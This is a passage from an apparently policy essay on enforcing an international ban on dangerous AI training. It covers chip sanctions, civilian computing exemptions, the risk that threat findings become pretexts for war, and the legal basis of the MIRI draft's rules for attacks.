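The program would still fall behind developers that could buy new chips. Sanctions would therefore help if the danger came from having the world's best model, but they would only delay the danger if it came from any model above a fixed level of ability. Scher and colleagues fear the second danger, so they also want to find existing chips and restrict research.

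A country with its own chip industry, such as China, can also outlast a ban. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone won't stop it from developing advanced AI. The objection is weak for nearly every other country, because so few companies make the necessary machines and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today and that this will probably remain true for some years.

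### Hospitals and ordinary businesses

A ban on dangerous training could also deprive hospitals and businesses of useful computing. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could allow clusters with slow connections between the chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. A hospital could then use an existing model to read scans, but a large training run on the same machines would be impractical.

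The slower connections of Nvidia's H800 didn't stop DeepSeek, so inspectors would have to require much slower ones. The rule would also need updating as developers found ways to train with less communication. Remote access to supervised chips in another country might serve civilian users better, but it would leave them dependent on a foreign government. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites the American license requirement for the H20 in 2025, and its later reversal, as evidence that such dependence is risky.

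### A pretext for force

Some governments would fear that a finding of a threat was the first step toward war. In 2003 the United States and Britain failed to win support for a new resolution before invading Iraq, and justified the invasion partly with a 1990 resolution that had authorized force to free Kuwait. In 2011 the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya, and the campaign ended with the government overthrown. Russia and China, which had abstained, have distrusted such resolutions since.

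An AI resolution could cite Article 41 alone, as the Iran resolutions did, and state that it does not authorize force. An attacker then couldn't use the legal argument made over Iraq, that Council resolutions had already authorized force. The wording couldn't prevent an attack by a government willing to act without the Council's permission, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran in June 2025.

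The MIRI draft, by contrast, sets rules for attacks in advance. An attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit itself to stopping the AI program, and leave when the threat had ended. The draft also forbids using an attack as a pretext to seize territory or change a government. These limits are sensible, but the Executive Council would judge whether the attacker had kept to them. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

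The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, and many governments reject striking first against a danger that has not yet appeared. Members could agree not to complain about attacks on one another, but they couldn't waive the Charter rights of a country that had never joined.
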